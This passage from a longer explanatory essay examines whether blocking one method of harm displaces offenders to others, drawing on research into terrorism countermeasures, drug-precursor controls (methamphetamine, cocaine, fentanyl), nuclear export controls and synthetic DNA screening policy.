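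These counts could also miss displacement because they leave out attacks that involve only one country. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that from 1970 to 2000 there were just over three of these domestic attacks for every transnational one. If a group gave up hijacking foreign airliners and began shooting local officials instead, the drop in transnational attacks would look like a success.

### The situational approach to terrorism

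Clarke later applied situational crime prevention to terrorism with Graeme Newman in *Outsmarting the Terrorists*. They argue that governments fight terrorism much as they fight ordinary crime, by acting after the event. They want governments instead to study opportunities as an attacker does, then protect vulnerable targets, control tools and weapons, and remove everyday conditions that make attacks possible. They cite the fall in hijackings as an example of the value of reducing opportunities.

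Their approach gives a reason to expect limited displacement even among committed terrorists. A group that is willing to kill must still find a suitable target within reach, get weapons that its members can use, and carry out each step without being caught. If a different kind of attack requires skills and contacts that the group lacks, it may have too little chance of success to be worth trying.

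Hsu (2011) tested this argument in *Unstoppable?*, a doctoral dissertation that Newman supervised. He used the Global Terrorism Database to examine three situational measures, and looked for changes in weapons, targets and types of attack. In most cases he found that the measure worked without displacement. This contradicts the economists' results, but it relies on similar before-and-after comparisons and has some of the same weaknesses.

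Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2018), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed ten years of research and found much support for the approach. But they thought researchers had paid too little attention to displacement and to adaptation, in which offenders learn over time to get around a measure.

### Attacks on American targets after September 2001

The United States greatly strengthened domestic security after al-Qaida hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001. If terrorists move to weaker targets, they should then have attacked more Americans abroad. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested this with data from 1994 to 2013, using the same general method as Enders and Sandler. Attacks on US targets fell significantly both at home and abroad.

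According to the study, most foreign groups hostile to the United States were fighting local conflicts, mainly against other targets. Few had ever attacked in another country, so tighter American security changed little for them and left them with no blocked attacks to replace. This is a good reason to doubt that large numbers of attacks moved overseas. It also means that we can learn little from the study about the few groups that were capable of striking inside the United States. Besides tighter security, those groups faced the American invasion of Afghanistan and the disruption of al-Qaida's training camps and leadership, so the totals don't show how much of the fall came from protecting targets.

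The attacks that continued abroad were deadlier. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall found in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020) that the share of attacks on US targets overseas that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the increase was 18 percentage points. The share did not change significantly for attacks on other countries' targets, so a worldwide trend towards deadlier terrorism is unlikely to explain the increase.

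The share of attacks that kill someone can rise even if the number of deadly attacks doesn't. Suppose 23 of 100 attacks killed someone, and security then prevented 64 of the others. The same 23 deadly attacks would make up 64% of the remaining 36. The share could rise because precautions mostly stop amateurs, because experienced groups put more effort into fewer attacks, or because American military action provoked more violent opponents. Under the last two explanations, but not the first, someone does more harm.

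Better protection of aviation and US diplomatic targets did not seem to make attacks on them more violent between 1970 and 2001. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) describes research by Hsu and McDowall that found no increase in attacks with casualties, although they had considered that terrorists might use greater force to overcome stronger defences.

### Counting attacks is not the same as measuring harm

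Even a one-for-one switch could leave people better or worse off. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, and Sandler considers the attacks that replaced hijackings and embassy raids more harmful to society. If so, this was malign displacement, and deaths could have risen even if the total number of attacks fell. Neither work compares the total deaths, injuries and other losses that screening prevented with those it may have caused.

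The number of attacks can be a poor measure of harm. In Sandler's yearly figures, transnational attacks fell 18% from 2000 to 2001, from 426 to 348, but deaths rose from 405 to 3,572, almost entirely because of the four hijackings on September 11.

Those hijackings also show that a blocked method may become available again. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that hijacking partly returned between 1978 and 1981. Some hijackers smuggled plastic guns past the metal detectors, and others threatened to ignite bottles of what they said was flammable liquid. Sandler adds that news reports let terrorists copy one another's innovations quickly, much as car thieves could buy equipment that someone else had designed. An evaluation would have missed this adaptation if it ended in 1976, and would have missed the most important attack, on September 11, 2001, even if it continued until 2000.

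### Protecting targets or reducing resources

Enders and Sandler think governments should concentrate on reducing terrorists' money, weapons and recruits. Protecting airports makes one kind of attack harder compared with the others, which encourages terrorists to switch. A group with fewer resources can carry out fewer attacks of any kind.

Some ways of pursuing a group can increase attacks for a time. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for about three months and returned to their earlier level within a year. Sandler suggests that terrorists brought forward attacks they had planned for later. If attackers use up their supplies in such a surge, the lull that follows may be mistaken for a delayed success of the raid.

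Clarke and Newman also recommend controlling weapons, so doing so is not a large departure from the situational approach. If most attacks require the same input, denying terrorists that input leaves them fewer alternatives than protecting one target at a time. Explosives are an important input, since bombings made up more than half of all transnational attacks between 1968 and 2021, but they are hard to control because many can be made from ordinary goods. According to Sandler, the bomb that damaged the World Trade Center in 1993 contained fertiliser and diesel fuel, cost about $400, and caused $550 million in damage.

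## Do controls on drug-making chemicals last?

Drug makers, like bomb makers, depend on chemicals that have ordinary uses. Many also go into medicines or plastics, so governments seldom ban them outright. Instead, the United States began restricting trade in 1989, and other countries followed. The restrictions cover precursors, which producers turn into illegal drugs, and other chemicals used in processing. Drug producers are often well organised and steadily motivated by money, so these controls are a harder test of situational prevention than measures against joyriding or suicide during a passing crisis. Some of the controls caused severe shortages, but most of these faded within a few months or years as producers switched to other suppliers or chemicals, or moved to other countries.

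### The American methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, felony methamphetamine arrests by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

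A general decline in drug use would not explain these figures. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), notes that hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, while those for alcohol rose slightly. Few users seem to have replaced methamphetamine with another drug. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially.

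The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests came close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. If admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over those eighteen months, the shortage prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. The benefit may have been greater, because methamphetamine use had been rising before the shortage began.

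### Why the shortage happened and why it ended

An official of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency behind the 1989 chemical control law, told PBS that methamphetamine suited chemical controls because there were "relatively few chemicals and they had relatively few legitimate uses". Large producers also bought in bulk through a limited number of channels. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that over eighteen months ending in 1995, the DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of one key ingredient bound for drug cartels. In the United States, the authorities closed a company that had been diverting chemicals to illegal producers.

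Suppose producers need ten tonnes of an ingredient each month and one distributor provides six. Closing that distributor removes 60% of the supply in a day. If a hundred shops each provided 1% of the supply, the police would have to close sixty of them to remove as much, and producers would have time to adjust during the closures.

But a shortage also raises the price of methamphetamine, so anyone who can still make the drug earns more from every batch. By contrast, if half the burglars in a town give up, the others don't earn much more from each house. In the model described earlier, blocking the main route usually leaves the value of the alternative unchanged, but in a drug market it raises that value. A supplier who was too expensive or too risky at the old price may be worth using when the price has tripled.

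*Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control*, an account of the DEA's efforts in the 1990s, describes how traffickers adjusted by using substitute precursors and diverting shipments from domestic and foreign distributors. Congress responded by extending the law to products it had previously exempted. Average methamphetamine purity across the mainland United States fell by about 17 percentage points after the 1989 law, 68 after a second law in 1995 and 29 after new rules in 1997, but recovered between these falls. After the 1989 law, purity began to rise again within three years and passed 80% of its former level within five. The laws together disrupted the market several times in a decade, though no single law solved the problem.

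### What the wider evidence shows

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies, published between 2003 and 2023, that measured the effects of 37 interventions. They judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. Among the effective ones, the largest changes included a doubling of price, a 40% fall in purity and a 43% fall in the number of people who had used the drug in the past month. The effects lasted from a few months to seven years. Their counts also show where intervention worked best:

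| Target of the intervention | Number | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| A single company | 2 | 2 (100%) |

The retail figure is generous, since some of those rules counted as effective only because police found fewer illegal laboratories afterwards.

The total of 14 also seems to count one success twice. The review lists the August 1995 law and the closure of the chemical company that year as separate interventions. Researchers who studied the law found that hospital admissions in California fell by 48%, arrests by 51% and purity by 68 points. For the closure, the figures were 50%, 50% and 70 points. These are almost certainly two measurements of the same shortage, and nobody can say how much of it each intervention caused.

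The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Twenty of the 26 studies come from the United States, 23 concern methamphetamine, and none concerns fentanyl. A team led by James Cunningham produced twelve of the 26. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, examined all twelve and found the results for American methamphetamine in the 1990s convincing, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia had independently reached similar conclusions. He was less sure about the results for cocaine, heroin, Canada and Mexico. In one study of Mexico, for example, the team dated the first intervention to January 2005, which coincided with a sudden change in the data, but the government had only decided to tighten its controls by then. Two of the team's other studies used November, when the government began to restrict imports.

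### Three reasons for failure

Some regulations covered chemicals that producers were not using. In 2005 the United States restricted mixtures containing a chemical that heroin producers need. The price, purity and seizures of heroin did not change, probably because producers had been using the chemical in its pure form, which the 1989 law already covered. Giommoni and colleagues point out that the rule may still have kept producers who ran short of the pure chemical from turning to mixtures, though an evaluation would not detect this benefit.

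Other regulations affected only small producers. In the mid-2000s many American states limited sales of cold medicines that people were using to make methamphetamine at home. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) found that these laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no change in methamphetamine consumption or drug arrests. Users could apparently buy methamphetamine elsewhere, and large producers had never relied on local pharmacies.

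In the remaining cases, suppliers adapted. Giommoni and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, who estimated that the American controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Near the Mexican border, imports then grew from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85%. Prices there rose by 30% to 35%, and by 40% to 55% in the areas furthest from the border. Freylejer and Orr calculated that imports cancelled between 62% and 83% of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused. This was large but partial spatial displacement. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found no change in price, which would imply that imports cancelled the whole increase.

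Adaptation can also change who runs the trade. The Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, when small producers made most of its methamphetamine. In *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, Petruželka and Barták (2020) found no fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but organised crime groups and foreign nationals became more involved. These groups could get the ingredients from neighbouring countries with looser rules. In Canada, hospital admissions for methamphetamine rose by about 20% after each of two new regulations. Cunningham's colleagues suggested that sophisticated organisations had replaced small producers there too. Giommoni doubts this, because other researchers found that the number of Canadian sellers, importers and exporters was growing. If sophisticated organisations did take over, the displacement was malign, because the controls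 gave them the small producers' customers.

The controls may also harm people outside the drug trade. Another study in the review found that theft and burglary rose by 3% to 4% after American states restricted cold medicines. People who had been making their own drugs may have begun stealing to buy them, though the review contains no evidence of this.

### The substitute that was missing from the list

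The 1989 American law also restricted a chemical that producers use to process cocaine. Cunningham's team found that the price of cocaine rose by 36% and that the effects lasted one to two years. A direct substitute remained unregulated until December 2006, seventeen years after the law restricted the original chemical. American production and exports of the substitute surged in the early 2000s.

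The second restriction appears to have been much more effective than the first. The price of cocaine doubled, its purity fell by 35%, and the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. These changes showed little or no sign of reversing over five to eight years of data. If the restriction caused them, closing an alternate route produced the most durable success in the review.

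Giommoni gives two reasons for caution. First, cocaine takes about 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, yet the team assumed that the restriction affected street prices immediately. The delay from the processing stage would be shorter, but even six to twelve months would cast doubt on the result. Second, in July 2006 Colombia had appointed a new defence minister, who concentrated on disrupting cocaine production and trafficking instead of destroying crops. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures there rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26%.

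Giommoni and colleagues propose checking cocaine prices in other countries that also import from South America, since a real shortage of the chemical should have raised prices there at about the same time. Any fall in supply after 2006 was not permanent. Jim Crotty, a former DEA official, writes in Small Wars Journal's *What If We Paid Suppliers to Keep Precursor Chemicals Out* (2026) that global cocaine production has surged to record highs in recent years.

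### Methamphetamine after three decades of controls

Producers in Mexico took over much of the American methamphetamine market, and Mexico then introduced its own controls. In 2007 the authorities closed a pharmaceutical company they suspected of importing precursors illegally. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and Cunningham's team estimated that the number of Americans who had used the drug in the past month fell by 45%. Mexico banned the main precursors almost completely the following year, with no detectable effect in the United States. Closing one large supplier seems to have had more effect than the broader ban, though there may have been little supply left for the ban to cut off.

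After the Mexican controls, police in the United States seized less of the most potent type of methamphetamine and more of the weaker types. This was fairly benign tactical displacement, because producers were still in business but each dose probably did less harm. The drop in potency didn't last. In the second half of 2018, seized methamphetamine that the DEA sampled averaged 97.5% purity, according to the *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2019), compared with 90% before the 1995 shortage. The price per pure gram fell from $68 to $56 between 2013 and 2017. The alternative method was at first worse than the original, as the rational choice account would predict, but producers improved it.

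Methamphetamine has also become cheaper in New Zealand, where its price fell by close to 50% over seven years while the authorities made record seizures (The Spinoff, *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ*, 2026). The drug might be even cheaper without precursor controls, but the controls have not kept it scarce.

### Did a chemical shortage reduce fentanyl deaths?

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so potent that two milligrams can kill. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold over fifteen years, then began to fall in mid-2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade helped cause the fall. They combined government data from the United States and Canada with discussions of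 shortages on Reddit. They describe the disruption as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", since much of the trade relied on precursor chemicals from China. In the University of Maryland's announcement, Driscoll (2026) is more confident, calling Chinese restrictions the most likely cause.

Several facts suggest a shortage. Crotty reports that the average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from 19.5% in 2023 to 10.3% in 2025. The DEA said in its 2025 assessment that many Mexican producers were having trouble getting key precursors. Deaths also fell in Canada at about the same time, despite its very different drug policies. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports that fentanyl concentrations fell in urine tests of people entering methadone treatment in Chicago, a measure that doesn't depend on what the police seize.

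Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested the argument by region. If purer fentanyl kills more people, deaths should have risen when purity rose. The DEA's national purity figure rose from 12.8% in July 2022 to 25.8% in September 2023. Over the same months, the fentanyl death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose by 9% in the West. Deaths and purity fell together over the following year, but many other things were changing then, and overdose deaths from 2019 to 2024 were more closely correlated with consumer price inflation than with fentanyl purity.

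Dasgupta and colleagues also found a serious problem with the purity data. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on testing seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy. This weakens both the case for a national shortage and part of their own test. The apparent rise in purity in 2023 may never have reached users, in which case falling deaths in those months would be little evidence of whether purity matters. Their analysis casts doubt on the published evidence for a national shortage but does not rule one out, and they accept that fentanyl may have become weaker in particular places.

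Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, examine several rival explanations. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, so he is not a neutral judge, but some of their points are strong:

- **Naloxone.** This medicine reverses opioid overdoses, and Americans could buy it without a prescription from 2023. But ambulance crews also responded to 25% to 30% fewer cases involving naloxone, which suggests that there were fewer overdoses and not just more rescues. Canada had made naloxone similarly available in 2016, seven years earlier, yet deaths fell there at about the same time.
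- **Treatment.** The government made it easier for doctors to prescribe buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, but the number of patients receiving it hardly changed.
- **Contamination.** Dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that can cause severe wounds. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, taking the drug differently or stopping. Midgette and Reuter think this may have contributed.
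- **Fewer people at risk.** Fentanyl had already killed about 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023, and survivors may have learned to use it more carefully. Midgette and Reuter could not estimate how much this mattered.

*Why have overdose deaths decreased?* puts more weight on the falling number of opioid users, and notes that a model published in 2022 predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023. A gradual decline in users could explain why deaths fell, but it does not explain as well why they fell so quickly. In one forecast that Midgette and Reuter discuss, opioid deaths would fall to 60,000 by 2032, but they were already below that in 2024. Deaths not involving fentanyl stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year, which also suggests that something specific to fentanyl had changed. A fentanyl shortage is therefore a plausible partial explanation, and Chinese controls are a plausible but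 less certain cause of the shortage.

Newer evidence suggests that any shortage has ended in part of the country. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, report urine tests of people in treatment for drug problems. In the western United States, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268% over the next two years, leaving them about 50% higher than at the start. Fentanyl powder, which is usually stronger, had largely replaced counterfeit pills there, and overdose deaths began rising in several western states in late 2024. In the other three regions, concentrations in the third quarter of 2026 were still 34% to 65% below their early 2023 levels.

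Crotty says Mexican groups reportedly began experimenting with alternative chemicals during the shortage. Nobody has shown that this caused the western rebound, which could also reflect a change in who supplies the region. But the timing resembles that of earlier drug shortages, and the difference between regions is another reason to doubt a single national explanation.

### When controls on materials have held

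Controls have worked best when the largest producers needed the chemical and had no good substitute ready. Researchers can identify such a chemical fairly easily after a shortage, but officials have to identify it beforehand, when producers are hiding their methods. Seizing the finished drug is a poor alternative. Jonathan Caulkins, who also worked on the supply-shock paper, told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers can usually replace a lost shipment.

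Controls also work better where only a few firms handle the material. The wholesale rules in the review succeeded more often than the retail rules, and the closures of single companies in the United States and Mexico had some of the largest effects. Chemicals with few legal uses are easier to control because officials have fewer legitimate sales to check and the restrictions cost other industries less. China's chemical industry is much harder to control because it accounts for more than 40% of world production, which makes illegal shipments difficult to pick out. Crotty suggests paying manufacturers to keep precursors away from traffickers, but acknowledges that traffickers might find another chemical, supplier or country.

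How long controls last also depends on where the drug can be made. Giommoni and colleagues found that controls on methamphetamine precursors typically worked for between four months and two years, while the effects on heroin lasted two to five years and those on cocaine up to seven or more. They suggest that heroin and cocaine producers have fewer chemical substitutes and can't move as easily because they depend on crops. Giommoni had doubted the estimates for those two drugs, so this pattern is tentative. If a drug can be made almost anywhere, neighbouring countries need similar rules, or the trade can move across the border, as it did from the United States to Mexico.

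Finally, governments have to keep up with substitutes. The cocaine case suggests that restricting a substitute can have a large effect, but the seventeen-year delay gave producers plenty of time to exploit it. Keeping up has since become harder because suppliers now design chemicals to fall outside the regulations. Officials can restrict likely substitutes in advance, but this places some burden on legal users. The same trade-off arises for nuclear and biological materials, where waiting to see which substitute people use could do far more harm.

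Strict enforcement may be another condition, but none of the 26 studies examined it in depth. When a control stopped working, researchers often could not tell whether producers had found a way around it or officials had stopped enforcing it.

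## Can access to weapons materials and self-copying technology be denied?

Access denial is most likely to work for a material that is hard to make and can't be copied. The uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons fit this description fairly well. Controls have probably slowed the spread of these weapons, although a capable country can now build the key equipment itself. Dangerous DNA is harder to control, because a DNA sequence is information and the machines that make DNA from it are spreading. A machine that could copy itself would be the hardest to control, since anyone who obtained one could supply everyone else.

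### The material that every nuclear weapon needs

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) lists six ways a country can acquire nuclear weapons: develop the technology at home, develop it with other countries, buy it, smuggle it, capture an enemy's facilities, or divert help that international organisations gave for peaceful purposes. Every country that built a bomb used more than one of these, so blocking one would rarely have ended a programme.

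But all six routes require fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Every nuclear-armed country has relied on highly enriched uranium, plutonium or both. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that weapons need, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the used fuel. Methamphetamine producers who lost one ingredient could often switch to another, but weapons builders have found no substitute for fissile material. That makes it a chokepoint, an input that all or most routes to an outcome require.

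Fissile material is much easier to deny to a terrorist group than to a government. A group without a reactor or an enrichment plant would have to steal the material or get it from someone who already has it, so guarding existing stocks blocks nearly all of its options. A government can build its own plant, so the dispute over nuclear controls is mostly about whether exporters can keep the equipment away from governments that want it.

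### Export lists and safeguards

Exporting countries keep lists of sensitive items, and a company needs a licence from its own government to sell one abroad. Officials consider who the buyer is and what the item is for, and they require buyers of the most important items to accept safeguards. The main club of exporters is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and the Soviet Union began to organise in 1975. Its members follow the same guidelines, so a buyer whom one member refuses can't simply turn to another. Members rarely sell enrichment or reprocessing technology.

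Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. A country declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declared amounts with their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The inspectors can't prevent a government from taking material for a bomb, but they may discover that some is missing. "Full-scope" safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear material and facilities, including plants it built without help. In situational prevention terms, safeguards increase the risk of being caught, whereas export lists increase the effort needed to build a weapon.

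Before the suppliers organised, exporters had their own version of the displacement objection, which was that if one country refused to sell, another would. Gheorghe describes how Indian officials took advantage of this by negotiating with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, and telling each enough about the others to keep the offers improving. In the 1950s Canada and the United States helped India acquire a research reactor. The Americans contributed ten tons of heavy water, which their analysts thought India might have bought elsewhere if it had not needed it so soon. Washington hoped that selling would at least give it some influence. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium made using the Canadian reactor and reprocessing technology of American origin.

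Each seller was probably right that refusing alone would have achieved little. If they had all refused, they might have achieved a great deal, because India would have had nobody else to ask. The displacement objection can therefore be correct about any single supplier's refusal even if it is wrong about a joint one.

### Did Pakistan and Iraq switch routes?

In 1976 France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but it withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan built its first weapons with enriched uranium instead. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor in the European enrichment industry, had returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. By the middle of 1976 he was running an enrichment laboratory, so Pakistan was already pursuing both routes about two years before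 France withdrew. The withdrawal may have led Pakistan to put more effort into enrichment, which would be tactical displacement, but it didn't create the alternative.

Burglars rarely prepare a second method in case the first one fails, but a government has the resources to do so. It may then find switching easy by the time anyone blocks the first method.

Khan bought parts for the laboratory through European companies and middlemen. From about 1987 his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, calls it "secondary proliferation" when countries that once bought weapons technology begin to export it. He thought traditional controls could sometimes slow this trade but left it largely unaffected. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme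 that December, and Khan confessed on television the following February, after his network had been selling for more than fifteen years.

Iraq is a clearer case of switching methods. Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq then greatly expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium, at first with a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned. Historians disagree about how serious Iraq's weapon plans were before the raid, and some think the raid made them more serious. An air strike is also very different from an export control.

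The second attempt ended with the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors dismantled what they found, and American investigators confirmed after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had not rebuilt its programme under sanctions. Iraq had switched to another route when one was closed, but its effort ended when nearly all of them were closed at once. Few governments could apply that combination of military defeat, inspection and embargo to another country, and the sanctions greatly harmed ordinary Iraqis.

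Iraq had also bought much of its equipment without attracting attention, because the items had ordinary industrial uses. In 1992 the supplier countries extended their controls to such goods, but buyers adapted again. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that middlemen have often sent goods through third countries to avoid scrutiny. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* says that officials keep reacting to new smuggling methods instead of anticipating them. Researchers have made much the same criticism about drug precursors.

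### Can a country build the equipment itself?

American officials recognised the danger of the gas centrifuge early. In 1960 the United States tried to persuade its European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. A State Department adviser had warned that a number of countries could otherwise use the technology, openly or secretly.

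R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this barrier has since disappeared. He studied the history of centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and concludes that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. The machine dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing has improved since. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s in *3 Questions*, an interview with MIT News. A secret centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect.

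On this account, controls only delayed the spread of centrifuges, though for perhaps two decades, far longer than most controls on drug-making chemicals have lasted. Kemp thinks governments should concentrate on the reasons countries want nuclear weapons, such as threats from neighbours and the prestige a bomb brings. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes in a review of Kemp's article that American nuclear specialists have been divided since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or influence demand. Criminologists have had almost the same argument over whether to prevent crime with locks or with jobs.

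Gheorghe makes the opposing case. She counts the countries that acquired nuclear weapons in each of three periods and attributes the slowdown in acquisitions largely to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

| Period | Length | New nuclear-armed countries | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | 30 years | 7 | One every 4 years |
| 1975–1990 | 16 years | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | 24 years | 1 | One in 24 years |

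South Africa also gave up its weapons in the last period, so the total did not grow. In the late 1970s, a dozen or so countries were seeking weapons or the ability to make them quickly. Gheorghe argues that many of them would have succeeded if enrichment and reprocessing plants had remained on sale.

The timing fits her theory, but ten cases can't rule out other explanations. The countries most eager for a bomb and best able to build one presumably built one first, which would have produced a slowdown anyway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970. The number of countries seeking weapons also fell, and by 2014 Gheorghe counted only one, Saudi Arabia, that still wanted even the ability to make them. Some may have given up because nobody would sell them a plant, but others may have lost interest. If Kemp has the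 dates right, the slowdown began just as it was becoming easier to do without foreign suppliers.

Kemp's evidence also has a gap, because most of the countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Their histories show that many countries can build the machines, but are weaker evidence of how quickly a determined government could do so while hiding from inspectors. At a Carnegie (2010) event, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and the weapons analyst David Albright stressed that would-be nuclear powers usually get help from other states, firms or smugglers. The Belfer Center adds that China, India and Pakistan have continued to buy restricted goods illicitly despite their sophisticated industries. This suggests that making everything at home is not as good as buying some of it abroad.

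The two positions are closer than they appear. Kemp would keep export controls because he thinks they still help to restrict more advanced centrifuges and other ways of making fissile material, and can add to the difficulties of a badly organised programme. He gives Libya as an example and Iraq as a possible one. Controls that leave a country with a slower and less reliable route can also prevent a weapon if its government changes its mind in the meantime. South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s but dropped the purchase under strong pressure from the United States, which also guaranteed its security. Blocking the purchase gained time, and the alliance gave South Korea a reason not to look for another technology.

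### Who screens orders for synthetic DNA?

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. The service could also help someone recreate a dangerous pathogen, so many companies check both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", such as those from dangerous viruses, and staff ask about the customer's identity and purpose. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work for Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds measures against engineered pandemics, call synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology.

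Synthetic DNA is harder to control than fissile material because a sequence can travel anywhere as a computer file. Control depends on the comparatively small number of companies and machines that can turn the file into DNA, and even that control is incomplete. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (Wang, 2026) cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that some ways of altering an organism's DNA don't require making it from scratch.

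Screening was voluntary at first. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), private groups developed software for it in the mid-2000s, companies formed consortia, and the American government published its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010. In April 2024 the government made screening a condition of federal research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The following year President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules.

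The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes the main requirements (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats). Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

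The policy doesn't cover buyers who use private money. In a 2024 podcast transcribed by Podchaser, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA had federal funding. The policy probably covers a smaller share of the risk, because someone planning an attack can avoid applying for a grant. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may screen everybody, but NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost and could undercut competitors that screen.

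Some suppliers appear to take advantage of this freedom. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites tests in which several American companies were willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking about the customer. Large suppliers have asked for a legal duty to screen. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a universal rule would make screening more cost-effective, because careful firms would no longer be at a disadvantage and the cost would be spread over more orders.

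Two bills in Congress would close much of the gap. One, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

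Other governments have moved in the same direction. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers in December 2025, in a draft Biotech Act that needs the approval of the European Parliament and member governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty if foreign companies had to screen in order to sell in the United States. That would do little about companies that don't want American customers.

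### Can a blocked buyer find another supplier?

Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers. Partial protection may achieve little when offenders can keep looking for an easier target, as the earlier example of car thieves showed. But continuing to look is riskier for a buyer than for a car thief, because a suspicious order can bring a visit from the FBI, while walking past a locked car takes only a few seconds.

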